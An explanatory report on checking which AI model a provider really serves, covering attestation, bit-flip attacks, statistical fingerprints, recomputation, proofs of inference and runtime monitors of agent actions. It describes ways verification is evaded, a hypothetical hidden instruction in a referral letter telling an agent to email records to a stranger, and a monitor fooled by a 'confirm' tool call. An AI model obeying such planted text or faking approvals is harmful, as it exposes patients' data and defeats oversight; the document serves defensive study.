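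The hospital would still have to decide how old a quote can be. Sokolov proposes that each record of an AI agent's action refer to a fresh attestation result, so a reviewer can tell what state the machine was in around that time. The hospital could apply the same rule to drafts and reject any that came from a machine without a good quote in the previous five minutes.

### Changes made and undone between checks

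Could a verifier simply check so often that no intruder had time to come and go? De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon worked out the cost for a small controller chip running at 8 MHz. They assumed that the fastest intruder needs a million processor cycles, or an eighth of a second, to get in, do its work and erase itself. Checking just 4 KB of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles. To leave no gap longer than the intruder needs, the chip can do at most a million cycles of useful work between checks:

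> 1 / (1 + 3.6) ≈ 22%

It spends the other 78% of its time checking itself. A real intruder could also be much faster, because changing one output that switches on a motor takes far fewer than a million cycles.

Their alternative, RATA, adds a small circuit that detects writes to program memory. When a write happens, the circuit records the time where no software can alter it, and the next attestation covers that record along with the program. An intruder who restores the original program must write to memory, which updates the record. If the recorded time is later than the last update the verifier authorized, the verifier can detect the intrusion even if every byte of the program is now correct.

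Many cheap chips have no reliable clock, so another version of RATA stores the verifier's random challenge from the first check after a change. The verifier can then tell whether the memory has changed since the last good check, but not exactly when.

Either version needs less than 5% more circuitry and adds no running time. It can also save time, because while the record stays the same, the chip needs to attest only the record, which is about ten times faster than attesting 4 KB of program.

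RATA covers only program memory, not data, on chips with about 64 KB of memory in total. The idea would suit model weights, since nothing should write to them once they are loaded, but a manufacturer would have to build the circuit into its GPUs.

### Recording the path a program took

An attacker can also misuse a program without changing its code or the code's hash. A running program records in memory where to continue after each subtask. An input designed to overflow the space reserved for it can overwrite those records, so that the program runs its own instructions in an order the programmer never intended.

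Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, introduced control-flow attestation to detect this. They divide the program into blocks of instructions with a jump at the end of each. At every jump, a protected part of the processor updates a running hash:

> new = H(old, block just finished)

This is much like extending a TPM register, except that it records steps instead of files. The verifier computes the values for legitimate paths in advance and compares the result with them. Loops would make this unmanageable, because each number of iterations gives a different hash. C-FLAT therefore hashes the path through each loop separately and reports how many times the program followed it.

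The researchers tried the method on the controller of a syringe pump, a program of 13,000 instructions, and attacked it in three ways. One attack strung together existing pieces of code to dispense liquid that nobody had requested, which produced an unknown hash. The other two altered stored data, one changing the dose and the other the table that interprets the keypad. These two attacks followed legitimate paths, but a verifier who knew what dose or key press to expect could detect them from the loop counts.

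Attestation took 1.2 seconds for a dose of 0.5 ml and 4.8 seconds for 2 ml. Such a pump might take an hour to deliver either dose, so attestation would add only 0.03% to 0.13% to the delivery time. The same delay would matter much more in a program that has to answer quickly.

In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, found that existing GPU attestation checks programs only as they load. Their system follows a program's execution path on both the main processor and the GPU. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and the system keeps one record for each group of 32, since the threads in a group normally run the same instructions together.

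WarpGuard also records which GPU program the main processor launches at each point. Otherwise, an attacker could replace one approved program with another and leave both hashes correct. In the researchers' example, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another approved model that nearly always reports a clear path.

Recording each function call made eight image-processing models run 1.9 to 6.9 times slower on a small NVIDIA board. Recording every block made them 15.5 to 120 times slower, and one object detector processed only about one image every five seconds. In other tests, most of the overhead came from general-purpose tracing tools, so dedicated hardware might reduce it a lot.

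The prototype detected a real attack on a GPU program, but it is unfinished. It collects the main processor's path without verifying it, and a person has to inspect the launch records. It also identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast hash not designed to resist attackers, so an attacker could probably build a different program with the same hash.

A more basic problem is that a neural network goes through nearly the same sequence of multiplications whatever its weights are, so this wouldn't help the hospital much. If the provider swapped the approved weights for worse ones of the same size and shape, the execution path would hardly change. Control-flow attestation helps protect the software around the model, but it reveals very little about the model itself.

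### Weights that change in memory

Weights can also change after loading without any program writing to them. Reading certain rows of a memory chip rapidly can disturb the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU for the first time and reduced the accuracy of models by up to 80%. The file on disk was still correct, so a hash taken at start-up would still have matched. Bits also flip by accident, for example because of cosmic rays.

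NVIDIA recommended switching on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, this slows machine-learning tasks by up to 10%.

Error correction now looks like only a partial remedy. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs with error correction switched off. With it on, they could still cause errors that it couldn't repair, and a few that it didn't detect. The attacker has to run code on the same GPU, so a model with a GPU to itself is much less exposed. The experiments didn't cover NVIDIA's largest data-centre GPUs, which use a different type of memory.

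People reading the answers might not notice the damage. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model wrong more often but leaves it fluent, so the added errors look like the mistakes language models make anyway. The hospital's drafts would still be readable but would contain more wrong doses.

The direct approach is to hash the weights again while they are in memory, but according to *SilentStriker*, scanning billions of them takes too much computation to be practical. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes a less demanding method that selects the most critical weights, computes a short code from them with a secret key, and keeps comparing it with a stored copy. This method doesn't detect changes to any other weights.

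*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) covers far more of the weights by running the model itself. An ordinary model uses nearly all its weights to produce even a single token, and a change in one layer usually spreads through the layers after it. LM-Fix sends the model a fixed test input of about 200 tokens and compares the last layer's output with a stored reference; any difference means that something has changed.

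The method detected more than 94% of single flips and nearly all cases with several flips. On one small Llama model, it detected over 97% of half a million single flips. The check can run after the model writes each answer and before the user receives it, and it added about 1% to 7.7% to the running time. For the hospital, this would reduce the time between checks from hours to the time it takes to write one draft. LM-Fix can also repair the damaged weights more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

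LM-Fix would probably run into more problems in a large commercial service. The comparison has to be exact, so a server that rounds differently would need its own reference or would raise false alarms. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token, so a fixed input might never use the others. LM-Fix protects an honest provider from faults and outside attackers, but a dishonest provider could run the test on the approved weights and write the drafts with different ones.

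### Prompts, documents and approved updates

A new system prompt doesn't change the hashes of the program or the weights, and the other methods above might not detect it either. The program still follows its usual path, and LM-Fix's test input still produces its usual result.

The provider can fix the problem with prompts fairly simply by having the serving program reject any prompt, sampling settings or filter rules whose hash isn't on the approved list.

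Documents are harder to check, because the committee expects them to change. Suppose somebody adds a page with a wrong dose to the guidelines that the hospital's system searches. The hospital could accept only documents signed by authorized editors, and keep a hash of every document that contributed to a draft. The signatures would keep out pages from anyone else, and the hashes would help the hospital find the affected drafts later. Neither would stop an authorized editor from adding an incorrect page. Only a check of the system's actions or of the draft itself might catch that error.

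Frequent checks also cause frequent false alarms unless the verifier can recognize legitimate updates. The usual solution is a manifest that lists components with their approved hashes and a version number, signed by whoever has the authority to approve them. NVIDIA's verification service compares each machine's evidence with such a manifest. During an update, the verifier accepts both the old and the new manifest for a limited time, then rejects the old one. It must also reject earlier version numbers, because otherwise an attacker could reinstall a release that has a known flaw but a signature that is still valid.

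Other reference values have to change with the manifest. New weights need a new LM-Fix reference, and a new program needs a new set of legitimate paths.

The hospital's verifier should accept a manifest only if the committee has signed it, since otherwise the provider would be authorizing its own updates. While the verifier waits for the committee, the provider has to keep the old version running, or the doctors have to write their own summaries.

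### Gambling machines

Casinos have faced this problem for years. A slot machine's owner has an obvious reason to alter it and has access to it at any time, much like a provider that owns its servers. Regulators therefore approve the control program and require checks while the machine is in use. Many of the technical standards come from a testing company, Gaming Laboratories International (GLI). The Maine Gambling Control Unit, for example, has adopted GLI-11, the company's standard for gaming devices, as part of its requirements for electronic bingo.

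The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO) requires in its *Part E* that critical game software pass authentication just before start-up, automatically at regular intervals during operation, and whenever the operator or AGCO asks. The clause does not specify the interval, and AGCO approves each authentication method case by case.

For slot machines that run from a server, AGCO's *Self-Authentication of Gaming Software on the Server* requires a report after a failure that gives the date and time and names the invalid program. AGCO's gaming-device standards cover data as well as code. If a machine detects corruption in critical game data and can't recover, it must stop play immediately.

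In the United States, the Indiana Administrative Code requires control programs to test themselves for corruption and to detect 99.99% of possible failures of the storage medium. The machine must also be able to continue testing during play. The 99.99% requirement applies only to storage failures, so a simple checksum might meet it and still miss a change that a skilled cheat had designed to produce the same checksum.

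An inspector can also check the machine from outside. The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* requires a port through which the gaming commission's agent can authenticate the programs without removing the circuit board or the storage. GLI's *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023) describes the protocol, which the agent typically runs from a laptop. The machine itself still computes the answer, so a corrupted program might be able to fake it.

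The hospital could put similar terms in its contract, including checks on demand, a report naming the component that failed, and an automatic stop. But the hospital's model runs in someone else's data centre, so the hospital itself can only send requests and examine the answers, whereas an inspector can visit a slot machine and check its approved program, which is a fixed set of files.

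## Testing which model answered by statistics, recomputation and proof

The hospital can learn something about which model answered from the answers themselves, even if the provider offers no hardware evidence or owns the hardware that would produce it. How much it learns depends on what it can compare the answers with. A customer who can only ask questions needs a trusted copy of the model or a record of how the model used to answer. An auditor who has the weights can rerun the model on the same input. A provider willing to do far more computing can attach a mathematical proof to each answer, which the customer can check without the weights.

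### Comparing samples of answers

A single answer proves very little about which model produced it, because the approved model can give different answers to the same prompt. A verifier can instead collect many answers to the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets plausibly came from the same source. This is a two-sample test, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied to language models in 2024 under the name Model Equality Testing. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how easily a dishonest provider could evade it.

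The test computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

> MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the provider, and E means the average over many pairs. k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If both sources are the same model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and the result is close to zero.

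Suppose the models give one-word answers, and the trusted copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the provider's model gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), two from the provider's model match 50% of the time, and one from each also match 50% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

To test whether a distance of 0.18 could be due to chance, the verifier pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, and recomputes the distance. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of at least 0.18, the verifier concludes that the sources differ.

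In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models differed from the reference weights. That result is now too old to describe those services. An outdated prompt template can also change a model's answers, so the result doesn't mean that 11 companies were cheating.

A hospital that uses a closed model has no trusted copy, but it could have saved a few thousand answers during the March trial and compared later answers with them. This would test whether the model had changed since the committee approved it. It wouldn't show that the March model was the one the provider advertised, but the committee based its approval on the trial.

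### Subtle substitutions and recognised probes

A provider can cut costs by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Cai and colleagues ran the MMD test on three small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and their quantized versions. The test's power, or chance of detecting a real difference, stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is how often the test would wrongly flag an honest provider.

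The test did better on 70-billion-parameter models, but its power fell back to about 5% when the researchers took 20% of the answers from the quantized model and the rest from the original. They also trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version, and these did no better than chance, although similar classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time.

A substitute model that passes the MMD test could still do harm. The test used answers of at most 50 tokens to prompts from Wikipedia, and a model could pass such a test while making more mistakes than the original with rare drug combinations.

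A provider that recognises the test can pass it with any substitute. It compares each incoming prompt with a list of known test questions, sends the matches to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. The verifier's statistics are correct, but they describe only the test questions. Sampling tests are fairly easy to recognise because they repeat the same prompts many times. The hospital could use doctors' old notes as its prompts and spread them through the day's work, which would at least make them look like ordinary requests.

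### Fingerprints from one-word answers

When asked for random numbers, language models favour some over others, and the favourites differ between models. Bruckner asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100, 30 times each. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 preferred 53. Asking for random colours, animals, cities and so on gives further distributions, and all these distributions together form a fingerprint of the model. This fingerprint comes from the model's behaviour, unlike the fingerprint field that OpenAI used to supply.

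Bruckner used ten such tasks in four languages, for 40 combinations, on 165 models available through the reseller OpenRouter in July 2026. The study needed about 326,000 answers and cost $34.44. The distance between two fingerprints is their average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. This distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

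A verifier accepts the provider's claim if the distance is below some threshold. A strict threshold rejects more honest providers, and a loose one accepts more impostors. The usual summary is the equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common:

| Combinations used | One-word answers needed | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
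| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Even the longest test costs very little, but at its 7.3% error rate, a hospital that ran it daily would accuse an honest provider about once every two weeks. An alarm should therefore lead to a second test rather than legal action.

The impostors in these trials were other models, so the error rates don't apply to a quantized copy of the right one. The fingerprint also depends somewhat on the host. Bruckner measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen impostor scores worse than a randomly chosen honest case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.971 within a single collection of answers and 0.880 when the reference came from a different host. The test doesn't work on models that always reason before answering, because the number then comes from that reasoning.

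One odd result was that Writer's Palmyra X5, which the company markets as its own model, was as close to an open Qwen model as two halves of one model's outputs usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

Bruckner argues that a provider would struggle to keep a list of the questions, because they are ordinary and can be reworded endlessly. Future work will have to test whether rewording changes the fingerprint. The argument is also weaker for the hospital than for most customers. The hospital's account otherwise sends only doctors' notes, so a provider could notice questions about random animals without a list.

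A secret mark on every answer would remove the need for special questions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put the mark in the short reasoning summary that a model may show beside its answer. An auditor assigns each approved model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The auditor later counts the listed words in a summary and compares the count with what that model normally produces. The method needs the provider's cooperation during set-up, and it checks only the summary, so a summary could still pass if a different model wrote the answer.

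### Why the same model gives different tokens

An auditor with the weights could try to check which model answered by rerunning the model on the same notes and comparing the drafts word for word. The drafts usually differ even when the provider is honest and both sides make the same random choices.

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 1) − 1000 gives 0, because 1001 rounds to 1000, while (1000 − 1000) + 1 gives 1. The order of addition on a GPU depends partly on how many requests it is processing together, which keeps changing. Some models also send each token to only a few of their internal "experts", and the other requests in the batch can affect which ones.

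The differences are tiny, but they can decide which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and every later word then depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, set to always choose the most likely word, received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers.

Special software can fix the order of addition so that the same machine always gives the same result. It may also be possible to check ordinary software exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the apparent randomness comes from rounding decisions that a simulation of the GPU can predict and reproduce. An auditor who knew the exact software the provider ran could then demand identical numbers. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to decide how much difference to allow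 for, since the numbers can differ even when the provider is honest.

### Token-DiFR step by step

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each of the provider's tokens is from the token the auditor would have chosen. It works like this:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the weights, precision, temperature and other settings, and on a seed, so that both generate the same random numbers.
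2. At each position, the model gives every possible token *i* a score, called its logit, ℓᵢ. The provider's software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total, zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes this rule choose each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities require.
3. The auditor feeds the notes and the finished draft through its own copy of the model and computes the same totals at every position. Since the draft is already complete, the copy can process all positions at once, often with three to five times the throughput of writing. An early difference also can't spoil the rest, because the copy always continues from the provider's own words.
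4. The score for a position is the total of the auditor's preferred token, t̂, minus the total of the token the provider returned, t*:

> δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

5. The auditor caps very large scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from runs on trusted machines, which show how large the average gets when nobody cheats.

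Here is one position in a discharge summary, after the words "The patient should continue", at temperature 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| amoxicillin | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| antibiotics | 4.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| paracetamol | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The auditor's copy of the model would choose "amoxicillin". If the draft also has "amoxicillin", the score is 0. If it has "antibiotics", the score is 0.1, which a rounding difference might explain. If it has "paracetamol", the score is 1.1, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

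In a 400-token draft from an honest provider, perhaps 8 tokens differ by 0.1 each, so the average is 0.8 / 400 = 0.002. With a quantized model, perhaps 20 differ by 0.8 each, so the average is 16 / 400 = 0.04. A threshold of 0.02 would separate the two. These numbers are invented but realistic. In the experiments, honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.00 to two decimal places, and a version with 4-bit weights averaged 0.04.

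Without the shared seed, all three words would be reasonable choices, and the auditor could judge only whether the draft was plausible on average. A provider can manipulate that average. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its text looked, on average, as probable as the original model's. A test based on average probability then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model. The provider shouldn't choose the seed, because it could try many and keep the one that suited it best.

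### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each set-up. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the auditor. The hardest case was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with experts, when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, the A100 and the newer H200. The table gives the AUC for that case:

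| Change by the provider | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Model's working memory stored in 8 bits | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

The first result is impressive, since 300 tokens is less than one discharge summary. But it slightly overstates the method's performance, because an AUC also counts performance at false-alarm rates that nobody would accept. With false alarms limited to 1%, the figure drops to 0.9768 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.0000 at 1,000 tokens.

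With the same limit on false alarms, the method did no better than guessing at detecting the small temperature change, even after 10,000 tokens, or about 25 of the hospital's drafts. This was because honest differences between chips affected the scores more than the temperature change did. Some honest runs on A100s averaged 0.02, while the runs with the wrong temperature averaged 0.00. When the auditor used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

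Detecting rare faults also requires a different average. The researchers made the model ignore its own probabilities 1% of the time and pick at random from its two best tokens, a fault similar to but milder than those in Anthropic's servers. For the mixed GPUs, the ordinary average missed this fault, but an average that counted only the very largest scores detected it perfectly in 10,000 tokens.

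In November 2025 the researchers tried the method on five companies selling access to Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise and the need for a shared seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass this kind of spot check by using the genuine model only when the temperature is zero.

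The hospital's main obstacle is access to the weights, the seed and the complete input, including any hidden instructions the provider adds. The auditor needs all of these to recompute an answer. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model never has them. The provider would have to give them to an auditor both sides trust.

### Activation fingerprints

Tokens are a coarse signal, because a damaged model often picks the same token as an intact one, even though its activations, the numbers computed inside the model, change a little. In Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, the provider compresses the activations at some positions into a few numbers, using a random projection that the auditor also knows. The auditor recomputes these numbers from the text and measures how far they are from the provider's. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit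 weights with an AUC above 0.999, and the method doesn't need a shared seed.

But the fingerprint shows only that the approved model produces these activations when it reads this text, not that it wrote the text. A provider could have a cheap model or a person write the text, then run the approved model over it and send genuine fingerprints.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider would still have to run the approved model, so cheating would save nothing. But by their own estimate, reading a finished text often has three to five times the throughput of writing one, so having a cheaper model write the text and the approved model read it once might still cost less than having the approved model write it. The reply also doesn't help against a provider that wants to influence what the drafts contain. The researchers recommend using both methods where the stakes are high, since Token-DiFR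 checks the choice of words.

### Recomputing parts of a secret model

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for closed models in which the provider recomputes small parts of its own work under supervision. The provider first publishes a hash of the model. While the model answers, the provider saves the values that pass from one group of layers to the next and sends their hashes to the customer. If the provider later changes the saved values, they will no longer match the hashes.

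The customer later picks some groups of layers at random. A TEE on the provider's side loads those layers, checks the saved values against their hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for rounding differences. The customer learns only whether they matched. Unlike the other methods here, this one needs trusted hardware, but only for the audit. The model itself runs on ordinary GPUs at nearly full speed, and the TEE doesn't have to hold the whole model at once.

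If the provider falsified a fraction *f* of the groups and the customer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching it is about

> 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10% of answers are falsified, 20 checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one, but if 1% are falsified, the chance is only 18%. Repeated audits improve the odds, so the method is good at detecting frequent falsification but poor at detecting a single altered answer. Jin and colleagues leave attacks on the TEE itself out of scope, so a provider that owns the machine could fake the audit in the same ways it could fake ordinary attestation.

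### What a proof of inference establishes

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of weights by lists of numbers. Suppose a server claims that the table with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), multiplied by (4, 5), gives (13, 15). The client has secretly chosen the numbers 3 and 2, and has prepared one combined row: 3 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (6, 9). It now computes

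> 6 × 4 + 9 × 5 = 69 and 3 × 13 + 2 × 15 = 69

and accepts. Had the server returned (13, 16), the second sum would have been 71. With a real table, the client prepares the combined row once and can then check each product with a tiny fraction of the work. A server that doesn't know the secret numbers has almost no chance of finding a wrong answer that passes. *Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which a client hands over such products and checks the results, and the server does no work beyond the inference itself. Somebody has to prepare the combined rows from the weights, though, so this kind of check mostly suits open models.

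Proof systems extend random checks to every step of the model and remove the need for the client to have the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then turns the model's whole calculation into equations between whole numbers and produces a proof that all of them hold. In the notation of Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the proof establishes that

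> y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the answer, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r a seed that the server didn't choose. A proof is "zero-knowledge" if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

Such a proof would be much stronger than attestation for the hospital, because a copied chip key cannot be used to forge it and the hospital could check every draft separately. The proof still relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, on the program that checks it, and on somebody having linked the commitment to the model the committee tried. The committee could make that link itself by requiring proofs during the trial and recording the commitment.

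### What proofs cost in 2026

Until recently this was too slow to be practical. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 400-token draft would take about 12 days.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which can prove that an answer came from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are used for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second, including the prompt, on one H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un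 sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model. FlashProve is therefore more than 5,000 times faster.

Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving does for the same text. A provider with a million requests a day, each filling the 1,024 tokens, would need about 108 H100s running continuously just to produce proofs. The speed also depends on proving many requests together. *Maverick* cites 58.8 seconds for a single request.

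The proof's coverage matters more for the hospital. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and a patient's notes could use those up before the draft begins. By default it proves only the most likely next token, though it has an option to check every token of a reply against a looser rule. It doesn't check random sampling. Solberg adds that if the provider cuts a reply short, it still passes as a complete, shorter reply. So a discharge summary missing its last paragraph, which listed the allergies, would still have a valid proof.

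Solberg's own system, Sable, also from November 2026, proves a whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, took 92.5 seconds on one workstation GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as much work as computing the answer, depending on the length. If notes and draft together came to 4,096 tokens, the hospital's 200 drafts a day would need about five hours of GPU time and cost $13.

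Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. The hospital alone would reach that number in 95 days, so no company with a secret model could agree to provide them. The proofs are also large, at about 141 MB for 4,096 tokens.

### Proving the model that actually runs

FlashProve and Sable prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because their proofs use equations that need exact arithmetic, but providers normally serve a different version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies written by ordinary software matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the ordinary version on the most likely token at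 86.3% of positions.

A provider that wants to offer these proofs therefore has to serve the whole-number model. Solberg built software that does this. It runs nearly as fast as ordinary 8-bit software for a single user and about a fifth slower when generating for 32 users at once. The loss of quality looks small, with scores for general knowledge and school mathematics falling by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points on two Qwen3 models. But the hospital's committee would have to run its trial on the whole-number version, since that is the version it would be approving.

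Song's FlashProve-Next, which is not an Anthropic project, instead tries to prove the computations of ordinary serving software. The provider's software runs as usual and records intermediate values. The provider then commits to the record and proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct, to within the rounding error expected from the hardware. The system is meant to keep weights, hidden instructions and hidden reasoning secret.

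Checking only a sample means tolerating some cheating. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. The guarantee applies only to providers that falsify at least half of the work. A provider that falsifies exactly half escapes each check with probability 1/2, and escapes all 105 checks on one kind of work with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. This many checks are needed because the provider can secretly make new proofs until the random sample misses the falsified work. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of passing would be only about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion.

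Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model, corrupts nearly all of the computation, which puts it well above the limit. That is probably right for a provider trying to save money, but one that wanted to change a single dose in one draft would stay far below the limit. Lowering the limit to a tenth multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. The prototype is at an early stage. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, with weaker guarantees than the default.

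If the hospital uses a closed model, it can run the sampling tests on its own today. Every stronger method needs the provider's help, and the proofs that cover a whole answer don't yet protect the provider's secrets well enough for it to agree to provide them.

| Method | What the verifier has to have or trust | Cost | One answer or many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | A trusted copy or saved answers; a provider that doesn't recognise the prompts | Many full answers | Many |
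| One-word fingerprint | The same | 120 to 600 one-word answers, a few cents at most | Many |
| Marked summaries | An auditor's secret key; set-up with the provider | A small add-on for each model | One, but only its summary |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full input and seed | One reading pass for each answer checked | A few hundred to several thousand tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights and full input | One reading pass and a little extra data | One, but not who wrote it |
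| AFTUNE | A sound TEE on the provider's side | Saved records and some recomputation | Mostly many, since it samples |
| FlashProve | The commitment, cryptography and the checking program | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | One token by default; optionally a whole reply, by a looser rule |
| Sable | The same; open weights in practice | 41 to 50 times the computation | One whole answer |
| FlashProve-Next | The commitment, cryptography, the checking program and the stated rounding limits | Depends on how much cheating the customer tolerates | One answer, if cheating exceeds the limit |

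## Monitoring behaviour against a written specification

The limits of producer checks matter more once the approved model can take actions. Suppose the hospital turns its drafting model into an agent that searches patient records, files summaries, emails them to family doctors and deletes old drafts. If a referral letter from outside contained a hidden instruction to email records to a stranger, and the agent obeyed it, no producer check would detect this. The hospital would have to compare the agent's actions with a written rule.

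### From a rule to a monitor

Take the rule that the agent may delete nothing without earlier approval. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

> □ ∀a (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a))

Here □ means "at every point in the trace", ∀a means "for every item a", and ♦ means "now or at some earlier point". Whenever the agent destroys an item, the trace must already contain an approval for that item. The monitor looks for the opposite:

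> destructive(a) ∧ ¬♦ approved(a)

The monitor only has to keep a list of approved items to detect the deletion of an unapproved one. When an approval arrives, it adds the item to the list. When a deletion arrives, it reports a violation if the item isn't on the list. It never has to reread the trace.

Monitoring also requires turning the raw log into events. Kekatos and colleagues did this by matching keywords in tool names. A tool with "delete" or "purge" in its name counts as destructive, and one with "confirm" or "approve" counts as an approval. Tools that only read produce no event. They then replayed recorded runs from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which an agent makes a series of calls that each look harmless. In this version of the rule, an approval covers every later risky action in the same chain, not just one item.

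Chain 395 has four calls:

| Call | Event for the monitor | Approval so far | Monitor's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_db | None | No | Nothing |
| read | None | No | Nothing |
| confirm_for_deletion | approval(395) | Yes | Nothing |
| delete | destructive(395) | Yes | Nothing |

Chain 0 produces a single event, export(0), because the agent sends data out. The same rule applies to exports, and the chain contains no approval, so the monitor reports a violation.

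The monitor applied the rule correctly both times, but every chain in STAC is an attack, so it missed one when it didn't flag chain 395. In that chain, it counted a tool call as approval because the call's name contains "confirm", though nothing in the monitor's input shows that a person agreed to anything. Ferrando (2026) warns in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. The hospital should take its approval events from the doctor's own login, where the agent can't produce them.

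### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor has to report while the system is still running, before anyone knows how the trace will end. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. Given a rule and the trace so far, the verdict is:

- false, if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule;
- true, if every continuation would satisfy it;
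- inconclusive, in all other cases.

A monitor might check the rule "the agent does not send this summary until a doctor has signed it". If the agent sends the summary first, the verdict is permanently false. If the doctor signs first, it is permanently true. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive. With only true and false as verdicts, a rule that the system might still break would look the same as one it can no longer break.

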